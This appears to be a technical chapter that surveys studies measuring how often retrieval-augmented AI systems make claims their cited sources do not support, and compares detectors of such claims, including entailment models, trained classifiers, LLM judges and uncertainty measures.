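Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, ran over 200 preregistered legal queries through tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and reviewed the responses by hand. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained incorrect information or falsely asserted that a source supported a statement, which combines the truth and support definitions. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. In one case, Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool attributed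 a statement to a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

The hallucination rate also depends on whether incomplete answers are included in the denominator. Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters tool, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the queries, either by refusing or by failing to cite proper sources. Even if it hallucinated on only 17% of all queries, the lowest rate in the study, that would be more than 42% of its remaining responses.

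Two years later, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) took most of its legal questions from that study and added questions about research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The tested model had to cite sources for its factual claims, and a second language model, playing the user, asked two follow-up questions. Outside programming, the researchers used 100 opening questions per subject and sampled up to five claims from each answer. GPT-5-mini then looked up the sources and judged separately whether the reference was genuine and whether it supported the claim. A claim counted as a hallucination if it failed either check. On more than 120 claims about research papers, GPT-5-mini agreed with human annotators on 97.0% of verdicts about references and 87.9% of verdicts about content.

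The results for research questions show how differently the two failures respond to web search.

| Model | Web search | Reference failures | Content failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | No | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Yes | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the false references, but many real ones still did not support the claims they were cited for. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A model that has read only a paper's abstract can cite the right paper but invent the paper's findings.

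Search cut Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate across all four subjects from 60.0% to 30.2%, but that average mixes two units. In programming, the unit was the whole response, which counted as a hallucination if it contained any invented package, function or installation step. Opus 4.5's rate on this measure was slightly higher with search (29.0%) than without it (25.7%). In the other three subjects, the unit was the claim, and rates rose as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later ones, so errors cluster within conversations as well as within answers.

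*OpenBioRQ* (2026) counts citations. Three models working on unsolved biomedical questions produced 4,649 citations to real sources. According to one LLM judge, 37.4% of these citations supported the claim, 46.7% supported it partly, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper, so 62.6% would fail under a strict definition that requires full support. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%. The first judge's 15.9% depends heavily on DeepSeek-V4, which produced 72% of the citations and had the lowest share of wrong papers, 13.1%. Weighting the models equally would raise the average to 30%, although that figure is strongly affected by a model with only 97 citations.

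A citation can also point to the right document but the wrong place in it. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models page images from 711 PDFs, averaging about 41 pages each, and asked 1,897 questions. Each model had to answer and mark the paragraph, table or figure that supported the answer. A language model judge scored the answers from 0 to 5. A question counted as passed only if the answer scored at least 4 and the marked evidence either scored at least 4 for relevance or covered at least 60% of the elements needed to answer the question.

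GPT-5.4 averaged 87.1 out of 100 for its answers but passed only 59.0% of the questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged 86.1 and passed 76.0%. The 28-point gap for GPT-5.4 is not the share of correct answers with a bad citation, because the first number is an average score and the second is a share of questions. Across models, wrong pages and wrong elements accounted for 35% to 52% of failures, and carelessly drawn boxes for 1% to 5%. Most of the rest were wrong answers.

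The result also depends on the size of the region that a model must find. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* reports that the Gemini 3 models found the right page in over 87% of cases, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview marked only 66.0% of the essential elements. A correct answer with the wrong region marked is harder for the reader to check, but it is not a hallucination under the definition of Y if the document supports it.

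### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues collected their overviews by running 55,393 trending searches from the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google returned an overview for 13.7% of them. More than half of the searches were about sports. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a language model, split each overview into claims and compared them with the text of every page it cited. It found that the pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and gave conflicting information about 1.4%. Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and, after settling their differences, agreed with 98.

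The 11.0% total could still be too high. The crawler did not read social media and video sites, and many of the unsupported claims came from overviews that cited such a site. If those sites supported every such claim, the rate would fall to 5.3%. Pages cited for weather forecasts had also often changed by the time the crawler reached them. In the climate category, which consists largely of weather searches, 52% of claims appeared unsupported. Since one changed page can make every number in a forecast look unsupported, some of the clustering in these data probably comes from the audit itself.

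The researchers counted another 4.4% of claims as supported, although the pages supported them only in vaguer terms or by inference. One such claim gave an end time for the 2026 Oscars, based on the previous year's schedule and the ceremony's usual length. If a stricter reading of "support" excluded all these claims, the rate would rise to 15.4%.

The second audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), found far less support. The researchers submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of them. HallOumi, a classifier made by Oumi, compared each cited statement with the pages cited for it and found 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could check to be supported. In a sample of 100 statements, HallOumi accepted 54 and people accepted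 67. After correcting for this difference, the researchers estimated that 56.7% of the cited statements were supported (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%), which leaves about 43% unsupported.

Another 4,996 statements were factual but had no citation. If these are counted as unsupported, cited pages support only about 40% of the factual statements, even with the corrected estimate. This percentage is a fair measure of what a reader can verify by following the links. It is a less useful measure of Y, because Google may have retrieved supporting pages without citing them. It also doesn't measure accuracy, which had almost no correlation with support when the researchers graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians.

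The subject alone does not explain why one audit found 11% of claims unsupported and the other found 43%. In Xu and colleagues' health category, only 5.2% of claims were unsupported, though it contained just 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their harder questions and different labeller explain the gap. Their questions were longer, averaging 44 words, but within their data, support fell only from 52.2% for the least complex questions to 46.3% for the most complex. Complexity as they measured it therefore explains little of the gap.

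The labelling rules probably account for more. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview, whereas Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages cited for each statement. Google may also have changed the system between April and September. Neither team labelled the other's overviews, so we cannot tell how much each difference contributed.

### Which figures can be compared

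| Study | What it sampled | Unit | Labeller | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews for trending searches, March–April 2026 | Claim | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 11.0% |
| Same | Same | Overview | Same | 58% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews for health questions, September 2026 | Cited statement | HallOumi, corrected using human labels | 43% |
| Fan and colleagues | Opus 4.5 with search, research questions | Claim | GPT-5-mini | 29.6% |
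| *OpenBioRQ* | Three models, biomedical questions | Citation to a real source | LLM judge | 15.9% (wrong paper) |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-5.4, questions about PDFs | Question | Qwen3-VL-235B | 41.0% (wrong answer or evidence) |
| Magesh and colleagues | Legal research tools, 2024 | Response | People | 17–33% |

Comparisons within a study are safest, because the questions, unit and labeller stay the same. Fan and colleagues' results are good evidence that search reduces false references more reliably than it reduces unsupported content. Ma and colleagues' results are good evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview located evidence better than GPT-5.4 did.

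Hallucination rates from different studies can be identical but measure different things. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool hallucinated in about 33% of its responses in 2024. In 2026, Opus 4.5 with search had a rate of 33.0% on legal questions, most of them from the same collection as the Westlaw questions, but this is the percentage of claims rather than responses. If errors were independent, a 33% claim rate would put at least one error in 98% of ten-claim answers. This doesn't show that Opus 4.5 is worse, because Magesh and colleagues did not require a citation for every claim and check each one separately.

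Two studies that count the same unit may still check it differently. According to *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), checking claims against only the opening part of a passage inflates the unsupported rate severalfold. Results from tests through a programming interface also may not apply to the product that customers use. In *Sources of Truth*, 19.8% of responses obtained through the interfaces had no citation, compared with 7.3% of responses from the products.

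Some of the figures may also be out of date, because only the medical audit in the table sampled its system after mid-2026. Newer models may well do better on the same questions, but the older results don't show by how much. In *HalluHard*, for example, GPT-5.2's rate without search was 58.8%, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5.

An operator who needs the share of answers with Y = 1 therefore has to measure it on their own system. Unlike the outside auditors, they can log D for every answer and check claims against the text the model received. They should label whole answers, or at least record which claims belong to which answer, because a claim-level rate cannot be converted to an answer-level rate without knowing how errors cluster.

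## Checking an answer against the retrieved text

People can label a few hundred answers but not every answer from a live system, so an operator needs a program that estimates Y. Text-based detectors use only the answer r, the retrieved text D and usually the question q, so they work with any language model. Another group of detectors needs the word probabilities or internal activations of the model that wrote the answer. Text-based detectors differ in how much text they compare at once and in how they combine many comparisons into one score.

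### Similarity of embeddings

The cheapest check borrows its method from dense retrieval. If u and v are the lists of numbers, or embeddings, for a claim and a passage, the detector computes their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|).

The similarity is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. The detector keeps the highest similarity between the claim and any passage, and S is 1 minus that number.

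A high similarity means that two texts are about the same subject, which is what search requires, but a statement and its denial are also about the same subject. "You can also get a refund on sale items" shares its topic and most of its words with the policy's second sentence, which excludes sale items, so it would probably get a low S. The claim that the coat still qualifies on 20 March would probably get a higher S, because the policy mentions neither a coat nor a date. Any threshold low enough to catch the false claim about sale items would also flag the correct claim about the coat.

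Similarity is more useful for detecting when an answer moves to a subject that is not in the passages, or for choosing which passages to give a slower detector.

### Entailment models

An entailment model takes a premise and a hypothesis and estimates how likely the premise is to imply the hypothesis, contradict it or leave it open. It processes the two texts together, so it can learn to distinguish a statement from its denial. Early detectors applied such models to pairs of sentences. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* gives the example of SummaC, which combines the scores for sentence pairs, each made up of one sentence from the document and one from the summary.

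To match the definition of Y, a detector can take the best passage for each sentence of the answer, since one supporting passage is enough, and then the worst sentence, since one unsupported claim is enough. If E(dⱼ, cᵢ) is the estimated probability that passage dⱼ implies sentence cᵢ, the score is

S = 1 − minᵢ maxⱼ E(dⱼ, cᵢ).

The table applies this rule to the refund answer, with made-up probabilities and each sentence of the policy as a separate passage.

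| Claim | Implied by "refunds within 30 days" | Implied by "no refunds on sale items" | Best passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund within 30 days | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 2. Refund on sale items | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 3. Refund to the card | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 4. Coat qualifies on 20 March | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The worst claim scores 0.04, so S is 0.96 and the detector correctly flags the answer. But an answer with only the first two claims would get an S of 0.40 and pass at a threshold of 0.5. The policy's first sentence seems to allow refunds on everything when read alone, and the best-passage rule ignores the passage that contains the exception. The claim about the coat scores poorly because the policy doesn't give the coat's purchase date or price. The question does, so the detector should add q to the premise.

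The rule also fails when the support for a claim is spread over several passages. "Full-price items are refundable for 30 days, but sale items are not" follows from the two policy sentences together but not from either alone. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduces a detector of the same name, also takes the best document for each sentence, and explicitly assumes that a single document is enough to verify any supported claim. It suggests joining documents where this assumption fails, although its own datasets did not require this. Retrieved passages are much shorter than whole documents, so the assumption is riskier in RAG.

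### Splitting the answer into claims

A sentence can be only partly supported by its source. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a summary that says some airlines consider weather and labor problems to be beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the source, the expert accepts the excuse about the weather and rejects the one about labor. If the sentence is split into four claims, the claim that experts disagree about the weather is clearly unsupported. A detector that scores the whole sentence can easily miss the unsupported claim.

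RAGAS faithfulness and FActScore both use a language model to split an answer into claims and check each one. The score is the share of claims that are supported. RAGAS checks the claims against the retrieved text, while FActScore was originally used to check generated biographies against Wikipedia. The refund answer would score 0.5, because two of its four claims are supported.

A long answer with one invented claim can still get a high score. To detect every answer with Y = 1, an operator would have to flag any score below 1, and then the checker's mistakes accumulate across claims, as the model's do. A checker that wrongly and independently rejected 3% of supported claims would flag 26% of ten-claim answers that contain no error. The number of checks also grows with the number of claims and documents. According to *MiniCheck*, FActScore's biographies of 110 to 150 words contain 26 to 41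 claims each, and comparing every claim with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks.

Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. For example, a careless split of "You can get a refund within 30 days unless the item was on sale" produces "You can get a refund within 30 days", which omits the exception, and "The item was on sale", which the answer never claimed. A claim such as "It still qualifies" can't be checked until "it" is replaced with the name of the item it refers to, a step called decontextualization. RT4CHART, a detector built by Yu and colleagues, instructs the splitting model to keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may". It also withholds the retrieved text D from that model so that D cannot influence the wording of the claims.

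Splitting helps some detectors and harms others. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split the claims in 12 test sets and found that the average scores of ten detectors changed by between −0.2 and +0.5 points. Most of the claims were already single sentences. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* tested splitting on whole summaries and found larger effects. Splitting raised the average balanced accuracy of a 355-million-parameter version of MiniCheck from 62.5% to 68.8% but lowered that of a 7-billion-parameter version from 73.5% to 71.2%.

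### Detectors trained to recognise support

Developers can also train a model directly on documents paired with claims or answers and labeled for support, instead of combining many sentence-level scores. Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, offers one called the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). It takes the source and the answer and returns a consistency score between 0 and 1. The open version, HHEM-2.1, has only 110 million parameters. Vectara trained it partly on RAGTruth's training set but keeps the other details confidential.

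Human labels are expensive, so *MiniCheck* had GPT-4 write training examples in which support depends on more than one sentence. One of its procedures starts from a claim written by a person:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish the fact only when read together.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all the sentences, which becomes an example of support.
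4. GPT-4 writes another version without one of the sentences. If a further check by GPT-4 finds that the fact no longer follows, this version becomes an example of missing support.

To support the fact that the coat qualifies for a refund on 20 March, one sentence could say that the shop refunds full-price items for 30 days, and the other that the customer paid full price for the coat on 1 March. The fact no longer follows if either sentence is missing. The detector therefore receives the same claim with two similar documents and opposite labels, so it cannot succeed by matching topics. A second procedure starts from documents written by people and deletes their sentences one at a time.

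The researchers trained a model with 770 million parameters on 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from ANLI, an existing entailment dataset. They report that it matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost. The labels still depend on GPT-4's judgement, and errors created by removing a sentence from a document differ from those a model makes while answering.

Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, instead trained a model on RAGTruth's human-labelled spans to estimate the probability that each token in the answer is hallucinated. The detector reads D, q and r together, up to 4,096 tokens, so it can use evidence from several passages. It joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into a highlighted span. In the refund answer, it should highlight only "sale items" and "to the card you used".

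On RAGTruth's test set, Kovács and Recski report these results for whole answers:

| Detector | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS faithfulness | 62.0% | 44.8% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted as a judge | 46.9% | 97.9% | 0.63 |
| LettuceDetect, large version | 80.4% | 78.1% | 0.79 |
| RAG-HAT, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model | 87.3% | 80.8% | 0.84 |

LettuceDetect had the advantage of being trained on the same collection, with labels from the same annotators. It also did much better on restaurant descriptions (F1 of 0.89) than on question answering (0.70) or summaries (0.60), so its overall score overstates how well it would do in a typical RAG system. When Yu and colleagues tested it on their relabelled version of the test set, its detection rate was only 54.5%, and it fell to 23.3% on RAGTruth++, the smaller relabelled set without restaurant descriptions.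 Its precision stayed above 90% on both. The detection rates were probably low because LettuceDetect learned not to flag the kinds of hallucination that RAGTruth's original annotators had missed.

RAGTruth is in English, so detectors for other languages need new data. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) had a language model turn correct answers into hallucinated ones with labelled tokens, then trained detectors on them for Danish and Icelandic, which LettuceDetect did not cover. This is much cheaper than annotation, but the model was told to write these errors, and detectors can score worse on errors that occur naturally.

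FaithLens, by Si and colleagues, also explains its verdicts. To create its training data, the researchers gave documents and claims with known labels to DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a large reasoning model, which wrote its reasoning, an explanation and its own verdict. They kept an example only if the verdict was correct, the explanation made the model being trained more confident of the right label, and the example helped that model with a varied set of other cases. This cut the data from 52,000 examples to 28,000.

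After initial training on such examples, FaithLens underwent reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. It earned one point for a correct verdict, one for correct formatting, and one if its explanation led an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B model to the correct verdict. For the claim about sale items, an explanation that points to the exclusion should earn the last point, whereas just saying "the claim is wrong" gives the Llama model no evidence.

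Si and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for supported claims and the F1 for unsupported ones. Across the 12 test sets, FaithLens averaged 86.4, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 80.7 for MiniCheck. On the part drawn from RAGTruth, however, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 and FaithLens 86.8. Without the filtering, FaithLens's average fell to 81.2. All these figures come from test sets that were cleaned after an earlier review found that 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had wrong labels. Real answers include ambiguous cases, so scores could be lower in practice.

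### Language models as judges

An operator without training data can ask a general language model whether D supports the answer. Researchers call this a zero-shot judge because the prompt contains no labelled answers. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares seven prompts for this task. In one of the best, the judge labels every sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support (such as a greeting). The judge must give a reason for each label and quote an excerpt for "supported" and "contradictory". It may not use world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial".

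For the refund answer, a good judge would quote the 30-day rule for claim 1 and the exclusion for claim 2, and find nothing for claim 3. Claim 4 is less certain because no excerpt from the policy fully supports the statement about the coat, and the judge has to decide whether counting 19 days is trivial. To follow the definition of Y, an operator should therefore say in the prompt that the judge may use arithmetic, the calendar and facts about the customer's own purchase.

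The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Jacovi and colleagues tested GPT-4o on about 400 answers that people had labelled. With a template borrowed from a test of short factual answers, it detected 1.6% of the ungrounded answers and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the grounded ones. With the sentence-by-sentence prompt, the figures were 67.7% and 17.2%. A version that told it to double-check raised them to 82.3% and 39.2%. These prompt changes raised both rates, much as lowering a threshold would, but an operator cannot tell in advance how far a new wording will move them.

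Newer judges seem to raise fewer false alarms. In Kovács and Recski's table, GPT-4-turbo's precision implies that it flagged about 60% of the supported answers in RAGTruth. On the same collection, Liu and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 28.8% for gpt-6-sol, which detected almost as many hallucinations as GPT-4-turbo. The prompts differed, so the newer model may not account for all of the improvement.

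The next table compares the balanced accuracy of zero-shot judges and trained detectors on whole summaries, as reported in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*.

| Detector | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench | Average of four test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 52.8% | 50.3% | 58.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 64.4% | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 79.4% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
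| o3-mini-high, sentence-by-sentence prompt | 79.8% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o, sentence-by-sentence prompt | 82.6% | 65.9% | 76.6% |

The large judges did best on average, but the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck was close behind. The FaithBench scores are low partly because the benchmark deliberately uses articles on which existing detectors disagreed. Those detectors included HHEM and GPT-4o, which puts both at a disadvantage there.

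### The several judges of FACTS Grounding

Google researchers built FACTS Grounding to compare language models on 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens. A model must answer from the document alone, and one ungrounded claim makes the whole answer inaccurate, much as in the definition of Y. The first version averaged the scores of three judges from different companies, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because a judge may favor its own answers. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models.

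A vague answer can avoid hallucination by saying almost nothing, so the benchmark also counts an answer as inaccurate if all three judges agree that it fails to address the request. This rule lowered scores by 1 to 5 percentage points.

Several judges can still miss the same errors. Using the prompt chosen for each, the three judges accepted between 32% and 56% of the ungrounded answers in the human-labelled test as grounded. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and tested the new judges on 320 answers, 68 of which people had labelled as ungrounded. The counts below are calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall.

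| Judge | Ungrounded answers flagged | Grounded answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 (49%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 (68%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |

More than half of the answers each judge flagged were in fact grounded. If the false alarm rates were the same on the leaderboard, a model that never hallucinated would score about 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest reported grounding score, 74.2%, so the remaining 25.8% isn't a reliable estimate of its hallucination rate.

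Google also has an interest in the ranking, since it runs the benchmark, supplies one of the judges and enters its own models. The results from the first version are somewhat reassuring, because the OpenAI and Anthropic judges each ranked the models on a public and a private set of questions, and a Gemini model came first in three of these four rankings. In the fourth, the Claude judge put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first. In the second version, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 both judge and compete, and they came second and third for grounding, within the margin of error of each other. Cheng and colleagues report the average of the two judges' scores, which does not show whether either judge favored itself.

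### FaithJudge and Vectara's leaderboard

For each new summary, FaithJudge's prompt to the judge also includes other summaries of the same article, with the hallucinations that people marked in them. In the refund example, the prompt would contain earlier answers about the same policy, including one in which an annotator had marked a promised card refund as unsupported. The judge could then detect the same mistake in a new answer.

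The test used FaithBench, which has ten annotated summaries for each of 75 articles. For each summary, the judge received the annotations of the other nine summaries of the same article. With o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model, as the judge, FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 summaries with clear hallucinations (81%) and 27 of 203 consistent ones (13%), a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. Without these annotations, the same model reached 68.8%. On question answering from RAGTruth, the gain was smaller, from 81.6% to 85.4%.

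Annotators considered the unsupported additions in 84 summaries benign. All 84 would count as hallucinated under the definition of Y, but FaithJudge flagged only 34 of them.

FaithJudge needs annotated answers based on the same source, so it suits a benchmark with fixed documents better than a live system. A shop could annotate answers to its most common refund questions, but those examples would not help with a question that retrieves a new document.

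Vectara uses both HHEM and FaithJudge to rank language models. Its original leaderboard, launched in 2023, reports the share of each model's summaries that HHEM flags. The summaries are of short articles, with a median length of about 217 words, and the leaderboard has covered more than 130 models. FaithBench's human labels cover ten of these models, which form 45 pairs. The HHEM leaderboard ranked 16 of these pairs in the opposite order to the human labels. FaithJudge reversed only six, but it used human labels for the same articles.

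Vectara's position resembles Google's, as it sells RAG software, builds the detectors and publishes the rankings. Current and former Vectara staff also wrote much of *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, which compares the two detectors. The study openly reports HHEM's weaknesses and bases its evidence for FaithJudge on human labels. But a developer's own detector can still affect the published rates considerably. The number of hallucinations counted in the same 511 answers by o3-mini-high was 64 with o3-mini-high as the judge, 29 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 94 with Llama 4 Maverick, a range of 5.7% to 18.4%. The order of the models was far more stable, so the leaderboard is a better guide to which models hallucinate less than to how often each one does.

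### RT4CHART: checking passages, then the whole text

RT4CHART combines claim splitting, entailment labels and an LLM judge. It is designed to catch both details that a judge overlooks in a long text and support that is spread over several passages. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. A judge compares each claim with overlapping chunks of D, normally 25 sentences long with 10 shared between neighbours. It labels the claim as entailed, contradicted or absent in each chunk. One contradiction outweighs any number of supporting chunks. Without a contradiction, one supporting chunk is enough.
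3. The judge checks the claim again with all of D in the prompt. If a chunk supported or contradicted the claim, the prompt points to that chunk, but the judge must find its evidence afresh.
4. The detector flags the answer if any claim is contradicted or absent.

Suppose the shop's policy is long and its two refund rules fall into different chunks. The first chunk may seem to support a refund on sale items, but the second contradicts it, so the claim is treated as contradicted. This corrects the best-passage rule's error. The combined claim about full-price and sale items could be wrongly marked as unsupported, because neither chunk supports all of it. The third step can correct this by checking the claim against both rules together.

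In tests by Yu and colleagues, shrinking the chunks from 25 sentences to 15 lowered precision from 77% to 68%, with little change in the detection rate. We would expect this if small chunks separate claims from their supporting text and the final check does not correct all the resulting errors.

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, RT4CHART reached an F1 of 0.776 on RAGTruth++. The paper describes this as an 83% improvement over the best competing detector, HHEM, which scored 0.424. But a single prompt to GPT-4o mini, which the paper tests separately, scored 0.727, so most of the improvement over HHEM came from using an LLM judge. The full procedure raised the detection rate from 63.0% to 71.8% but slightly lowered precision. Reading all of D in the third step added 6.3 points to the detection rate on this set but made no difference to F1 on the larger relabelled set.

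The choice of judge mattered more. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, an open model, raised the detection rate on RAGTruth++ to 98.3% and F1 to 0.887. On the larger set, the same change reduced precision from 78.1% to 66.3% and F1 from 0.845 to 0.795. An operator who swapped judges would therefore see very different numbers of misses and false alarms, although Yu and colleagues describe the method as robust to the choice of judge.

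The researchers also report two recurring weaknesses: RT4CHART can miss an answer that turns a possibility into a fact, and it can wrongly flag supported answers when passages conflict or repeat each other. They relabelled the larger set themselves, so independent labels would give a stronger test. Genesys, which sells customer-service software, helped fund the work and employs one of the researchers.

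### What a check costs

Si and colleagues published the cost of 1,200 claim checks for several models, and Yu and colleagues the cost of checking 2,675 whole answers. Dividing by the number of checks gives these averages:

| Detector | Unit | Cost per check |
|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | Claim | About $0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | Claim | $0.001 |
| GPT-5.2 | Claim | $0.013 |
| o1 | Claim | $0.12 |
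| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini | Answer | $0.010 |

Checking an answer with ten claims, one claim at a time, would cost about a tenth of a cent with FaithLens and about 13 cents with GPT-5.2. The FaithLens figure assumes a rented processor at $0.80 an hour, so each check would cost more for a company with too few customers to keep the processor busy. Kovács and Recski report that LettuceDetect handles 30 to 60 answers per second on one processor, which at the same rental price would cost less than a thousandth of a cent per answer.

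An operator could run a detector that needs little compute on every answer and send only the flagged answers to a judge that needs more. This would remove many false alarms, but hallucinations the detector missed would never reach the judge. With LettuceDetect as the detector, the combined detection rate on Yu and colleagues' larger set could not exceed 54.5%, however good the judge was. Lowering LettuceDetect's threshold would raise that limit but send more answers to the judge.

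## Reading risk from the model that wrote the answer

A detector can also examine the model that wrote the answer. It can measure the probability the model assigned to its own words, check whether the model gives the same answer twice, or examine the activations in its layers during generation. How well these signals work depends on why the answer lacks support. Either the retrieved text D lacks the evidence and the model answers from memory, or D contains the evidence and the model ignores or misuses it. The refund answer has one claim of each kind. The claim about cards must come from memory because the policy doesn't cover cards, while the claim about sale items contradicts a sentence in the policy.

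### Missing evidence and misused evidence

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) measured how often commercial RAG products answer when the evidence is missing. The researchers collected one web document for each of 1,000 short factual questions and uploaded the same documents to products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. The documents turned out not to contain the answers to 18 of the questions. The researchers asked every question three times, so each product had 54 trials in which a system that relied on its documents should have declined to answer.

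| Product | Trials answered, out of 54 | Correct answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | 53 (98.1%) | 33 |
| OpenAI | 12 (22.2%) | 6 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 (16.7%) | 6 |

All of these answers lack support, including the correct ones, which presumably came from the models' training. The researchers suspect that answering without support would produce more false answers on private documents, because the models would not have learned the correct answers in training, but they did not test this.

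All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product had the lowest rate. They disclose this and have published their logs. They also report that the OpenAI and Google products were instructed to decline when the documents lacked an answer, while their own product was not, so this difference should not have favored CustomGPT.ai. CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI differed by one question out of 18, which could easily be chance. Google's much higher rate is unlikely to be chance, but its product ran on a small "Flash" model with minimal reasoning.

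Evidence that models misuse retrieved text is harder to collect, because someone has to check what the text contained. Outside the 18 questions, CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers and Gemini 70, nearly all with retrieved sources, though these did not necessarily contain the answer. In pilot tests, the retrieved text contained the answer in a third of CustomGPT.ai's failures, though some of those failures were refusals rather than hallucinations. *Sufficient Context* (2024) provides more direct evidence by separating questions by whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer them. It found that even with sufficient text, models usually hallucinated more often than they declined to answer.

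Hu and colleagues traced how much each new fragment of an answer depended on each earlier piece of text. Unsupported fragments depended more on what the model had just written and less on the retrieved text. For example, after writing "You can also get a refund on", a model might complete the sentence in a familiar way without using the exclusion in the retrieved policy.

### Perplexity and agreement between samples

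A language model gives each token a probability based on everything before it. For an answer r with T tokens, perplexity is

PPL(r | q, D) = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(rₜ | q, D, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)).

If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. The minimum is 1, when every token has a probability of 1. A detector can use perplexity as its score S, on the theory that D makes supported words easier to predict than unsupported ones.

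Because perplexity is an average, one wrong word may barely change it in a long answer. If 39 tokens each have a probability of 0.9 and one invented number has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 1.17, compared with 1.11 if all 40 tokens have a probability of 0.9. An unusual but accurate phrase could raise it just as much. Perplexity also doesn't show whether a token was probable because of the retrieved text. "The shop pays refunds to the card you used" is a common sentence, so a model may find it easy to predict whether or not the retrieved policy mentions cards.

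Other methods sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they differ. Semantic entropy groups the samples by meaning, so that "30 days" and "a period of thirty days" count as the same answer. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, write it as

SE = −(1/K) Σₖ log P(cₖ),

where K is the number of groups and P(cₖ) is the total probability of the answers in group k. If all the samples give 30 days and their probabilities sum to 1, the entropy is 0. If two groups, one for 30 days and one for 14, each have a probability of 0.5, it is 0.69.

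Self-consistency methods, such as SelfCheckGPT, need only the text of the samples. One simple score is 1 minus the average similarity between them.

Agreement among samples does not show that D supports the answer, because these scores never compare the samples with D. If a model associates refunds with cards, it may promise a card refund in all ten samples and get a score near zero. It may also misread the same sentence every time. Conversely, one sample might mention the 30-day limit and another the exclusion of sale items. D supports both, but their meanings differ, so the score rises.

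Soudani and colleagues set out five conditions for how uncertainty should change when a system adds retrieved text. For instance, uncertainty should fall if the text supports the answer the model would have given without it, and rise if the text contradicts that answer and the model repeats it anyway. Existing methods met two of the conditions and violated the other three in most cases. The study focused on whether answers were correct, but a detector of unsupported claims needs the same sensitivity to the text.

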